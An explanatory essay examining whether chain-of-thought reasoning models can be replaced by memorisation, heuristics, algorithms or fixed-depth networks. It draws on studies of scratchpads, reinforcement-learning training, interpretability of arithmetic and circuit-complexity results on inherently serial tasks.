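# Can reasoning language models be replaced by other methods, and what does only reasoning achieve?

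## What reasoning models do and what replacing one could mean

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. These models did far better than earlier ones at competition mathematics and programming. The natural explanation is that they work through problems in steps, whereas earlier models mostly answered immediately. But the better scores do not show that the steps are necessary. A network with a very large memory might recall the answers, a bigger network might produce them at once, and a smaller one might guess a thousand times and keep the guess that passes a check. For some tasks, ordinary computer programs have worked for decades. Whether any of these methods could replace a reasoning model depends partly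 on experiments and partly on what "replace" means, which people often leave undefined.

### Tokens and forward passes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Hanada (2026) treats this calculation as the model's whole task in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of university lecture notes. One run of the calculation, called a forward pass, sends the input through a series of layers, each of which works on the numbers the previous layer produced. The number of layers is the same for every question; the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had 48. Software around the network then picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

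A model that must answer at once has one pass to compute the first token of its answer, and that pass has the same number of layers for 2 + 2 as for a sum of ten-digit numbers. If the model writes something else first, it gets more passes and a place to keep intermediate results. Every token it writes becomes input to all later passes, so a result from the last layer returns to the first layer as text, and the next pass can build on it.

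### From scratchpads to a thinking switch

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, applied this with what they called a scratchpad. To teach a model to add 29 and 57, they gave it training text that spelled out the school method: 9 + 7 makes 6 with 1 to carry, then 2 + 5 + 1 makes 8, so the answer is 86. They trained models of various sizes on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits. Models with scratchpads learned to add above a certain size, while models that saw only sums and answers failed at every size tested. When the task was to predict the output of small synthetic Python programs, tracing them line by line raised accuracy from 20% to 41.5%. But with only 374 human-written programming tasks to learn from, the scratchpad scored 5%, compared with 10% for direct prediction.

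The training soon turned out to be optional. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples in front of the question. Asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more, a model given ordinary examples answered 27. Given worked examples, it wrote out the two steps and reached 9. On GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems, the method more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT models and the largest of Google's PaLM models. It did not help models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters, which wrote fluent but illogical chains, and it helped little or not at all on single-step problems. Even the examples were unnecessary. Hanada reproduces results from Kojima and colleagues in which adding "Let's think about this logically" to arithmetic problems raised accuracy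 from 17.7% to 74.5%, while adding "Abrakadabra!" resulted in 15.5%.

Before o1, users had to prompt a model to get a chain of thought. OpenAI trained o1 to produce long chains unprompted. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard exam for American high-school students, with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, the company's ordinary chat model, solved 12%. OpenAI published few details of the training and kept the raw chains hidden. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) provided a public training recipe and models that anyone could download.

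The recipe uses reinforcement learning, which means adjusting a model so that outputs with high scores become more likely. It starts from questions whose answers a program can check, such as a contest problem with a numerical answer or a coding task with test cases. For each question, the model writes 16 outputs, each with a chain and a final answer. A fixed rule gives credit for a correct answer and for putting the chain between the proper markers. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each output's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 outputs have the right format and 4 have the right answer, those 4 end up at about +1.73 and the other 12 at about −0.58. The update then makes the tokens of the 4 more likely and those of the 12 less likely. The score does not depend on the steps in the chain, so chains that tend to end in right answers become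 more common whatever they contain. Over 10,400 rounds of this training, the chains of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained only in this way, grew steadily longer, and its AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The chains also became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added further stages of training, including a reward for sticking to one language. That reward slightly lowered accuracy, an early hint that the text that best helps a model reach an answer may not be the easiest for people to read.

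Thinking, as the companies call it, is now a setting. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes an "effort" control that trades quality against speed and tokens, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes models that by default adjust how much they think to the difficulty of the request. Some models let users switch thinking off. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, as of late November 2026 this is possible in models including Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 (Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5 only below the top effort levels), but not in Claude Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna accept an effort of "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Google Cloud offers no off switch for Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro.

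This makes it hard to find out what the chain contributes. The obvious experiment is to run the same model with and without it, but outsiders cannot do this on several leading models. They also cannot read or edit the original chain, because all three companies show summaries at most. Even where thinking can be turned off, a model can still write its steps in the visible reply instead of answering directly, as the models of 2022 did.

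### Text, sequence and language model

In February 2025 Hanada gave ChatGPT this problem: five apples cost 15 dollars, and someone buys 6 apples and 2 oranges, pays with 50 dollars and gets 20 back. How much does one orange cost? ChatGPT answered 5 dollars when told not to show any reasoning. When told to explain, it wrote out the working and got the correct answer, 6 dollars.

The solution takes five operations. An apple costs 15 ÷ 5 = 3, so six cost 6 × 3 = 18. The buyer spent 50 − 20 = 30, which leaves 30 − 18 = 12 for the oranges, or 12 ÷ 2 = 6 for each. Subtracting the change can happen at any time before the result is needed. The other four operations must be done in order, because each one after the first uses the previous result.

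One exchange with one chatbot is weak evidence that a problem needs reasoning. Even if the pattern held over many trials, the claim that only reasoning will do would be ambiguous. It could mean that any of three things is irreplaceable, and each of them could be replaceable while the other two are not.

One part that could be replaced is the written text. In latent reasoning, a network makes several passes over a problem and feeds its own internal numbers back in where a reasoning model would feed words. If such a network worked on the orange problem, the 3, the 18 and the 12 would never appear anywhere a person could read them. If it still arrived at 6 dollars, the sentences were unnecessary. But it would still have gone through steps that depend on earlier ones, over several passes, and it would still have taken a language model to work out from the English that "gets 20 back" calls for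 a subtraction.

Replacing sequential computation is different from replacing the text. Some sequence always remains, since the layers inside a single pass run one after another. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys evidence that networks do work through short chains of facts this way, in stages from layer to layer. The debatable claim is that one pass is enough, so that no pass has to build on the results of an earlier one. If a model can answer in one pass from the question alone, it doesn't need the text either, which is probably why people confuse the two claims. But a model could need the text without needing more than one pass. Suppose it finds the price of an orange in one pass only when a few reminders precede the answer, such as "this is a unit-price problem" and "money spent is money paid less change". No reminder uses a result from another, so somebody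 could paste them in all at once and in any order. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati expresses a similar view in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), comparing the chain of thought to mumbling words to oneself to jog the memory and doubting that it should be called reasoning at all.

The last thing one could replace is the language model itself. If *a* is the price of an apple and *o* is the price of an orange, the problem becomes 5*a* = 15 and 6*a* + 2*o* = 50 − 20. Any algebra program can solve these equations without error. But it still works through dependent steps, as the chain did, so it doesn't avoid the need to work in sequence. Its existence also doesn't help ChatGPT, which still gets the wrong answer when it leaves out the working. The program cannot read the question, so someone has to turn the English into equations. If a language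 model does that, the program has replaced only the easy part, which is solving them.

A result about one of these is therefore weak evidence about the others. If an experimenter garbles the chain and the answer doesn't change, that is evidence against the need for meaningful text, but the model may still need every extra pass. If a search program beats a reasoning model at a puzzle, the model may still need its chain to solve the puzzle.

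### Which inputs, how accurately, at what cost

Even with the claims apart, "replace" has several settings, and the answer can flip when one of them moves.

Whether a reasoning model can be replaced depends mostly on the set of inputs the replacement must handle. For the single question about oranges, a slip of paper with "6 dollars" on it can replace any model. For all questions with the same wording and different numbers, one line of arithmetic is enough. Neither works for word problems in general. Nye and colleagues also note in a footnote that a network may be large enough in practice to memorise the right outputs for every input up to a certain size. For addition, there are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100, and a table of their sums would fit in a pamphlet. For numbers of up to eight digits there are 10¹⁶ pairs, far more than the 100,000 examples in the scratchpad training set.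 Memorisation can therefore replace step-by-step work for small sums but not for large ones, while a pocket calculator can replace it for both.

Whether another method can replace a reasoning model also depends on how much accuracy the job needs. On AIME, GPT-4o is adequate if the job needs one problem in ten solved, but not if it needs seven in ten, which o1 can manage. The gap between them mostly reflects training, since an ordinary chat model can also write out its working, as ChatGPT did with the oranges. A majority vote over 64 attempts raised o1's own score from 74% to 83%, and picking the best of 1,000 attempts with a trained scoring function raised it to 93%. If the job needs 90%, a single attempt by o1 is therefore not an adequate replacement for 1,000 attempts with that scoring function.

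OpenAI also tested a version of o1 with extra programming training on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With 50 submissions allowed per problem, it scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. With 10,000 allowed, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. A comparison that gives a substitute thousands of tries and the reasoning model one, or the reverse, therefore doesn't show which method is better. The methods also use computation at different times. A chain of thought requires computation for every question, and Anthropic bills its customers for the thinking tokens even when it does not show them. Memorising answers takes a lot of computation in training but almost none afterwards. More computation at one stage can sometimes replace computation at the other. Hanada cites work by A. L. Jones on board games in which multiplying the computation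 in training by 10 gave the same improvement as multiplying the computation during play by 15. When only reasoning models seem able to do a task, other methods may just need a larger computing budget to do it.

The remaining choice is whether the substitute must handle kinds of input it has not seen before. Nye and colleagues trained models on sums of up to eight digits, then tested them on sums of nine and ten. The models without scratchpads failed completely, while those with scratchpads did better the larger they were. New kinds of input can also look very similar to the old ones. Pan and colleagues describe a study by Lin and others in which models doing arithmetic without written steps often treated the operations as if their order made no difference. This shortcut gave right answers on problems from a fixed template, but performance collapsed when the experimenters shuffled the order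 of the premises. Testing only the template would have shown that direct answering could replace the chain of reasoning for those problems, but would have missed the failure on shuffled ones.

A testable claim about what only reasoning achieves has to specify the problems, the model, the token budget and the accuracy in advance. One such claim would be that on word problems with up to ten dependent operations, premises in any order and wordings absent from the training data, a given model can get no more than half right in a single forward pass but gets nine in ten right with a chain of 2,000 tokens. This is much narrower than "only reasoning can do this", and it doesn't cover other methods, such as using a calculator.

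## Pattern matching, lookup tables and algorithms

"Pattern matching" can mean several procedures, which differ in how much they store and which inputs they get right. Critics often say that reasoning models only match patterns in their training data, but this alone doesn't show that the models do not reason or that something simpler could replace them. Addition is a good example for comparing these procedures because everyone knows the correct method and answers.

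### Four ways to add two numbers

A system that only memorises sums solves 347 + 285 by looking up the stored answer, 632. It has no answer for a sum it has not stored.

If a system that retrieves similar cases has not stored 347 + 285 but has stored 347 + 284 = 631 and 346 + 285 = 631, it produces an answer close to 631, which may happen to be the correct 632. This works only where the system has stored similar sums.

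A general algorithm is a finite procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a given kind, however long. One example is the school method of addition, which carries from column to column. It also requires memorized facts such as 7 + 5 = 12, but a hundred of them are enough to add numbers of any length.

A shortcut gives right answers on the tested inputs without carrying out the general method. Suppose a system adds the two digits in each column, and adds 1 more if the digits in the next column to the right add up to 10 or more. It correctly gets 632 for 347 + 285, but it gets 502 for 347 + 255, when the answer is 602. The tens digits add up to only 9, so the rule carries nothing into the hundreds, although the 1 carried from the units makes that 9 a 10. On random digits, this rule gets about 91% of three-digit sums right and about 65% of ten-digit sums. Its advantage is that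 no column depends on the result of another, so a network could compute all of them at once in a few layers.

A correct answer doesn't show which of these procedures produced it. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, tested for the difference by removing similar examples from the training data. They trained GPT-2 on about 10,000 sums of two numbers up to 99. When they held out sums at random, the model got all the held-out sums right. They then held out all 441 sums in which both numbers were between 40 and 60, and trained the model again on the rest. Accuracy on the held-out sums dropped sharply, even though the model still trained on more than 95% of all the sums. The same thing happened on four other tasks, and also when the models wrote out their steps.

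Hu and colleagues distinguished following rules from working from cases by what a system must memorise. A system follows rules if it needs only a finite set of facts that a reasonable training set can cover, such as 2 + 7 = 9. If it must learn 42 + 57 = 99 as a separate fact, it is working from cases. They tested models from 2019 and 2023 that they had trained on narrow tasks. As a remedy for reliance on cases, they trained language models to recite explicit rules and follow them step by step on sums of up to five digits. These models then added twelve-digit numbers with over 95% accuracy.

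A network can also change its method during training. Pan and colleagues describe experiments by Wang and others in which a more efficient general mechanism gradually replaced one that memorised answers. A model found to memorise answers at one stage of training may therefore not do so later.

### How large the table would have to be

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that holds a conversation purely by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side always makes sense, and they write that side's lines as a particular person might. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this for each new sentence, matching the whole conversation so far. The machine would respond sensibly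 to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the intelligence in its replies is that of the programmers, who thought of every line beforehand. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

Block estimated the size of the list. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation takes 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings to consider, more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour. This is a fair reply in a dispute about definitions, but it doesn't help anyone looking for a working substitute.

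In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque answered John Searle's Chinese Room with an argument centred on size. In Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows a book of instructions to write replies that pass for a native speaker's. Levesque replaced Chinese with arithmetic. Somebody who cannot add sits in a room with a book and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A is a table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty, one level for each number on the list. Each path ends with the sum.

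Book A needs 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so every atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ entries. (The usual estimate is nearer 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each would have to store even more.) Storing only part of the table doesn't help. If the book had 10²⁰ entries, about the most Levesque thought anyone could build, the chance that it contained a random list would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

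Book B is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table of digit sums and instructions for using it to add a digit to a three-digit number, sum a column of twenty digits, and work through ten columns from right to left with the carry. Each digit takes three lookups, so adding twenty ten-digit numbers takes 3 × 20 × 10 = 600 lookups. Levesque holds that a person who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

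Books C and D lie in between. Book D handles two columns at a time with a table of 10,000 entries, which halves the number of lookups. Book C uses a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and needs twenty lookups for the list, plus some work on the carries. A bigger table means fewer steps, but only Book A, which cannot exist, eliminates the sequence of additions.

A lookup table can reproduce any behaviour whose inputs and outputs have a maximum length, including that of a reasoning model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and a table with a good answer to each would replace any model on prompts of that length. Being replaceable in principle therefore doesn't distinguish one model from another, and the useful question is whether a method of feasible size can replace a reasoning model.

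Levesque goes further and argues that once the table is too big, the only way left is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. Levesque would call any such procedure addition. This is plausible for a system that gets every list right, but less so for one that only has to be right most of the time, as the one-column rule is on three-digit sums. Block had already allowed for such systems. People misread things and get bored, so a machine that only has to do as well as they do might manage with a modest store of conversations and "a bag of tricks". Block was thinking of the tricks used by ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words.

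### What researchers have found inside trained networks

Researchers have since looked for such tricks inside transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied automata, which are machines with a fixed set of states where each input moves the machine from its current state to the next. A light switch is an automaton whose inputs are "toggle" and "do nothing". The carry in addition is another, with states 0 and 1. A column whose digits add up to 10 or more sets the carry to 1, a total of 8 or less sets it to 0, and a total of exactly 9 leaves it unchanged. The obvious way to run an automaton takes one step per input. If each step used one layer, a network with a few dozen layers would run out on a long input.

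A faster method that is still exact is to combine the effects of neighbouring inputs before knowing the state they act on. In 347 + 255, the units set the carry to 1 and the tens pass it on unchanged, so together they set it to 1, and the hundreds column gets the carry that the one-column rule missed. Combining columns in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on handles 64 columns in six rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can do this for every automaton, with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough. For example, a transformer can run the light switch in one layer by counting the toggles and checking whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues call these solutions shortcuts because they use far fewer layers than the automaton has steps, but unlike the one-column rule, they can be right on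 every input.

Training may not find the exact versions. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, with sequences of 100 inputs. For each automaton, the best of 20 training runs got over 99% accuracy on new sequences. The models had seen at most a million sequences out of more than 10³⁰, so they had not memorised the answers. But on the light switch, accuracy fell when the share of toggles changed, and it dropped sharply on longer sequences. Liu and colleagues suspect that the networks counted the toggles correctly but had only memorised which counts were odd. If half the inputs are toggles, a sequence of 100 nearly always contains between 35 and 65 of them, so a network rarely sees a count like 80 in training. Transformers that learned to write out each state in turn, with a bias towards recent text, kept perfect accuracy in both tests.

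These were small models that had learned nothing else, but later studies found similar splits. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) examined language models trained to follow a series of swaps among objects. Some combined the swaps in groups across layers, much like the pairing of columns. Others first worked out whether the total rearrangement was odd or even, and then worked out the rest. The models that only combined groups tended to do better on new inputs. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports the same kind of competition in transformers that learn to sort lists. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out that many updates can be combined into one step only if the update rule has a suitable form, and that proving a shallow solution exists does not show that training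 will find it.

For models trained on ordinary text, the best-known evidence comes from Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied how Llama 3 and two older open models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in a single forward pass. Their main tool was to run a model on one prompt while replacing the output of one component with what it had produced on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer changed, the component mattered. In Llama 3 8B, a few components copied the two numbers to the end of the prompt, and the later layers then built up the answer. In each of those layers only about 200 neurons mattered, or 1.5% of the total. (A neuron here is a single unit that produces one number.)

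Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of all the answers in that range. Several neurons of this kind can together pick out a single answer, such as 158, which none of them could pick out by itself. Suppose some neurons raise the scores of answers from 150 to 180, others raise those of answers ending in 8, and others raise those of answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 has its score raised by all three groups. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

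They tested this by switching off the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy, which started at 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts that the heuristic covered, and by less on other prompts. The model's mistakes came from heuristics that gave the right answer too little support, not from a shortage of relevant heuristics, since the prompts it got wrong had slightly more of them on average. In Pythia, a model whose developers published its intermediate versions, the heuristics accounted for most of the model's performance at every stage examined, with no sign of a general method replacing them.

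A bag of heuristics is much smaller than a table and less dependable than an algorithm. But the boundary between heuristics and algorithms is not sharp. If each heuristic applied exactly when it should, and together they left no gaps, they would be a correct method for every sum within their range. They would still be useless beyond that range, whereas the school method can handle longer numbers by adding another column. Nikankin and colleagues also note that their models process a number such as 226 as one token, and that models which process single digits might work differently.

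Later work has found more structure in how models do arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits in a wide range of models, and argues that the models do more than apply heuristics. It also cites work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that found one pathway for the rough size of a sum and another for its last digit. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes Llama 3 8B as working through a sum in stages, layer by layer. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that a model's internal representation of a digit depends on whether a carry comes in.

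It is harder to show that a model uses this information as the school method would. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested this in Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and could read the carries off the model's internal numbers. If the model used them as the school method does, copying in the numbers from a problem with the opposite carry should have changed one digit of the answer. In 64 pairs of problems, this never gave the predicted result. A more flexible technique, which learned what to copy, succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases. Dalton acknowledges that the intervention may have been in the wrong place, but knows of no study that has established that a reasoning model uses a conventional algorithm internally. The evidence so far supports some algorithmic structure in open models, well beyond a lookup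 table, but does not settle whether any of them adds by a general method.

### Why "it doesn't reason" is not enough

With these distinctions, one can write out the critics' argument in full:

1. A reasoning model gets its answers by matching patterns in its training data.
2. A system that works this way does not reason.
3. Therefore a reasoning model does not reason.
4. If a system does not reason, some simpler method can do its job.
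5. Therefore a simpler method can do a reasoning model's job.

People who make the argument usually skip the fourth line and go straight from "it doesn't reason" to "it can be replaced". In 2026, Quanta Magazine interviewed four researchers who disagree about the first three lines.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who compared the chain of thought to mumbling that jogs the memory, comes closest to accepting the first three. He thinks that a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval", assembling a plausible result from pieces that resemble the worked solutions in its training data. He places this between pattern matching and reasoning, nearer to pattern matching. He doubts that the chain describes a real derivation, because producing one would be harder for a language model than guessing the answer. Yet he does not think the models are weak. He speaks of "wondrous times" and accepts that in 2026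 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

That result rules out memorisation of the finished answer, since no solution existed, but not approximate retrieval, because a new proof can consist of familiar moves in a new order. However, almost any success fits the retrieval account unless the account also predicts failures. Kambhampati expects models to follow a procedure only up to a limit set by their training, which he calls the inference horizon, and he sees that limit in a 2025 puzzle study by Apple. But the limit seems to be higher in newer models, so proponents of the account need to specify in advance where it lies for a given model.

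Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute agrees that reasoning models are more accurate than ordinary ones. But her own research found that they solved visual puzzles with surface-level shortcuts, which supports the first line of the argument for those puzzles, though not for every task. She worries that a model may be right for the wrong reasons. The one-column rule, for example, gets 347 + 285 right for the wrong reason, and a user who sees that correct answer can't tell that the rule fails on 347 + 255. This matters most when the results are hard to check.

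Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, treats the second dividing line as a matter of wording. He wants a system "to be able to apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not one calls that reasoning. This standard has the advantage of being testable. The one-column rule fails it. Book B passes, as would a network that combined columns in pairs without error, even though no schoolchild adds that way.

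Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects the first line of argument. He says that the company's model reasons "like a human would", and that Apple's results came from a quirk of training that models since GPT-5.5 do not share. He also says it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than to qualify each success with a theory about how they did it. Good results are enough to show that a model is useful, as Kambhampati would agree, but not that it reasons as people do. That claim needs evidence of how the model reached its answers, and for the unit distance proof OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought. Good results on one set of problems also do not show whether a model will cope with others, which is Mitchell's concern.

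Even if Bubeck is wrong and reasoning models match patterns instead of reasoning, it doesn't follow that anything can replace them. That depends on inputs, accuracy and cost. Mitchell gives the example of AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which works by statistical associations that nobody understands. Knowing this does not give a biologist a simpler way to make the predictions. Conversely, a person with Book B really is adding, but a pocket calculator can take over the job. Kambhampati's own account also gives a reason to keep the chain, because if its words help a model retrieve the right pieces, deleting them could lose the answer.

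The fourth line of the argument should instead be that the patterns are simple enough to be matched by a method that uses less compute. This is true of "226 − 68 =", but it can be false even for patterns that a model handles badly. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a transformer that learned to apply pairs of operations to strings of bits, with some pairs kept out of its training. On the hardest of four such pairs, it was right only 28.2% of the time, apparently because the training data left room for a shortcut. Kernel ridge regression, a standard method that predicts from similarity to known examples, was right 7.2% of the time on that pair.

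## Which tasks need computation in sequence

A network can add numbers exactly in a few layers by combining neighbouring columns, even though carrying seems to require working column by column. But complexity theorists, who study how much computation different tasks require, have found tasks that no network with a fixed number of layers can do at every input length, however it is trained, if a widely held assumption is true.

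### Cups and clocks

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Somebody swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 5. The row goes from ABCDE to BACDE, then BCADE, then BCEDA. The same swaps in reverse order give EABDC. Each swap acts on the row left by the previous swaps, so counting how many times each swap occurs is not enough to find the final order.

Suppose a clock hand starts at 0 and moves forward by 25 minutes, then 50, then 40. Following it step by step gives 25, 15 and 55. Adding the three numbers gives 115, and the remainder after dividing by 60 is also 55. Because the order of the moves doesn't matter, it is enough to count how often each number occurs, even for a million moves, and a network can do all of the counting at once.

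Both tasks have a state, a list of moves and a question about the final state. Mathematicians call them word problems, where the "word" is the list of moves. The possible moves form a group, which means that any two moves in a row are equivalent to a single move in the group, and every move has one that undoes it.

Tracking the cups also takes fewer steps than there are swaps, because neighbouring swaps can be combined in pairs, as with the carries. This handles 128 swaps in seven rounds. But as far as anyone knows, the cups need more rounds as the list grows, while the clock needs the same few rounds for a list of any length. A network with a fixed number of layers can therefore track the clock, but probably not the cups.

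### Why a longer prompt does not make a network deeper

Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower to higher layers and from earlier to later tokens. So in a network with 48 layers, any path from the question to the next token passes through at most 48 layers. A longer prompt gives each layer more tokens to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

Mozer and colleagues explain that a network tracking a changing state runs out of layers after enough updates. Each new state depends on the old state and the latest input, so the network can only compute it in a layer above the one that holds the old state. Every update therefore moves the state further up the network.

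Errors can start long before that. In an example from Mozer and colleagues, Fred gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash advised against sandals on a river bank, then answered that Fred was highly likely to find a cash machine there. They cite work by Lepori and others on a smaller Google model, in which the right meaning of "bank" appeared only in the deeper layers. The lower layers processed the later words without that meaning and used the common association between banks and cash machines. Newer models make this mistake much less often.

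A written token avoids the problem because it enters the next pass at the bottom layer. For the cups, a model can write the order after each swap. To produce the next order, it finds the last order it wrote and applies the next swap on the list, which takes a single pass. A chain of 1,000 tokens sends information through 1,000 passes, and the model can write a longer chain for a longer list.

### Transformers as circuits

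To prove that a single pass cannot do something, theorists compare the network to a Boolean circuit, a set of connected gates that each compute a 0 or 1 from other 0s and 1s. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

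The class TC0 contains the tasks that circuits with these gates can do at a fixed depth, which must be the same for ten bits of input as for ten billion. Each gate may read any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. TC0 includes adding up a list of numbers, multiplying, dividing and sorting, as well as the clock problem.

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a TC0 circuit can reproduce any forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers, even if the number of bits per stored value grows as the logarithm of the input's length. The circuit needs majority gates because of attention, the operation that lets a layer gather information from other tokens. Attention takes weighted averages, and with enough precision an average over all the tokens gives a count. A network with a fixed number of bits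 per value cannot count accurately once the input is long enough. Circuits from a smaller class, AC0, can reproduce its forward pass. These circuits have no majority gates and cannot determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s.

This limit is exact in at least one setting, where blank symbols are appended to the prompt. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that with enough blanks, fixed-depth transformers can do everything in TC0 if their precision grows, and everything in AC0 if it doesn't. Wider layers or a different type of attention make no difference. The blanks add room for parallel work but no depth, whereas running a block of layers repeatedly does add depth.

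The cup problem belongs to NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates read only two inputs but whose depth can grow as the logarithm of the input's length. In 1989 David Barrington proved that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, so a TC0 circuit for this task would lead to one for every problem in the class. Most theorists believe that no TC0 circuit can track five cups, although a fixed depth is enough for four.

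Merrill and Sabharwal, and separately Li and others, showed in 2024 that a transformer that writes enough intermediate tokens can solve problems that no single pass can solve.

### The ceiling of a task

These results concern whether a network can get every input right. A substitute for a reasoning model may only have to get most of them right, as the one-column rule for addition does. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, therefore asked how accurate a computation of fixed depth can be. For inputs *x* of length *n* with correct answers *y*(*x*), they define the ceiling at depth *d* and size *nˢ* as

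the highest value of Pr[*C*(*x*) = *y*(*x*)] over all circuits *C* with depth at most *d* and at most *nˢ* gates.

The circuits have the same types of gates as TC0 and may use random bits. The definition has to fix their depth and size in advance because a big enough circuit could be a lookup table, like Levesque's Book A, for any single input length.

The ceiling also applies to a model that always writes 20 tokens before answering, because its passes together form a deeper circuit whose depth is still fixed. A majority vote among a thousand direct answers has fixed depth too, since the model can produce the answers in parallel.

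He and colleagues distinguish three degrees of seriality. They call a task inherently serial, a term from Li and others, if no TC0 circuits can solve it for every input. A model that answers directly can still be right almost every time on such a task. Suppose nearly every list for the five cups contains at most three real moves, and all the other entries are "leave the cups alone". A shallow circuit can find the real moves by counting and look up their combined effect in a small table. It fails only on the rare lists with more than three real moves.

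A task is average-case serial if its ceiling stays below 1 by some fixed margin once the inputs are long enough. One example is tracking the five cups through a list of random rearrangements. The cups can end up in 120 possible orders, so a blind guess is right 1 time in 120. Each rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, and counting the odd ones shows which half of the orders contains the answer, so a guess within that half is right 1 time in 60. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth circuit does noticeably better than 1 in 60 on long lists.

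A task is maximally serial if even this sort of help is missing, so that the ceiling is the guessing rate plus an amount that vanishes faster than any fixed power of 1/*n*. The standard example allows only moves that take an even number of swaps, such as rotating three of the five cups. These 60 moves form a group called A5. Counting odd moves no longer helps because there are none, and A5 has no other feature that a shallow circuit could count, so the ceiling is the guessing rate, 1/60.

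To show that a shallow circuit that fails on some lists can do no better than guessing on random ones, the proof turns a hard list into a random one. Between each pair of neighbouring moves, it inserts a random move and the move that undoes it, and it adds one more random move at each end of the list. It then merges each original move with the inserted moves on either side. Every merged move is random, but the total has changed only by the two random moves at the ends, which are easy to undo. If a shallow circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random lists, one could run it on many randomized copies of a hard list at once, undo the end moves in each result, and work out the original total from the pattern of results. The whole procedure would be a shallow circuit that solves every list, which is impossible if TC0 and NC1 differ. Miles and Viola had proved a closely related result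 in 2013.

### Necessity, Depth and Locality

He and colleagues prove three theorems about the ceiling, which apply to any transformer regardless of its training.

The Necessity theorem shows that a model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling if its chain is erased before it answers. After the model writes its chain, an experimenter replaces it with filler, random tokens or copies of the question and forces an answer. The passes that wrote the original chain then no longer affect the answer. What remains is a replacement written without using the chain, followed by one pass, which together form a fixed-depth computation. On long enough A5 lists, accuracy must therefore fall to the guessing rate, however the model is trained.

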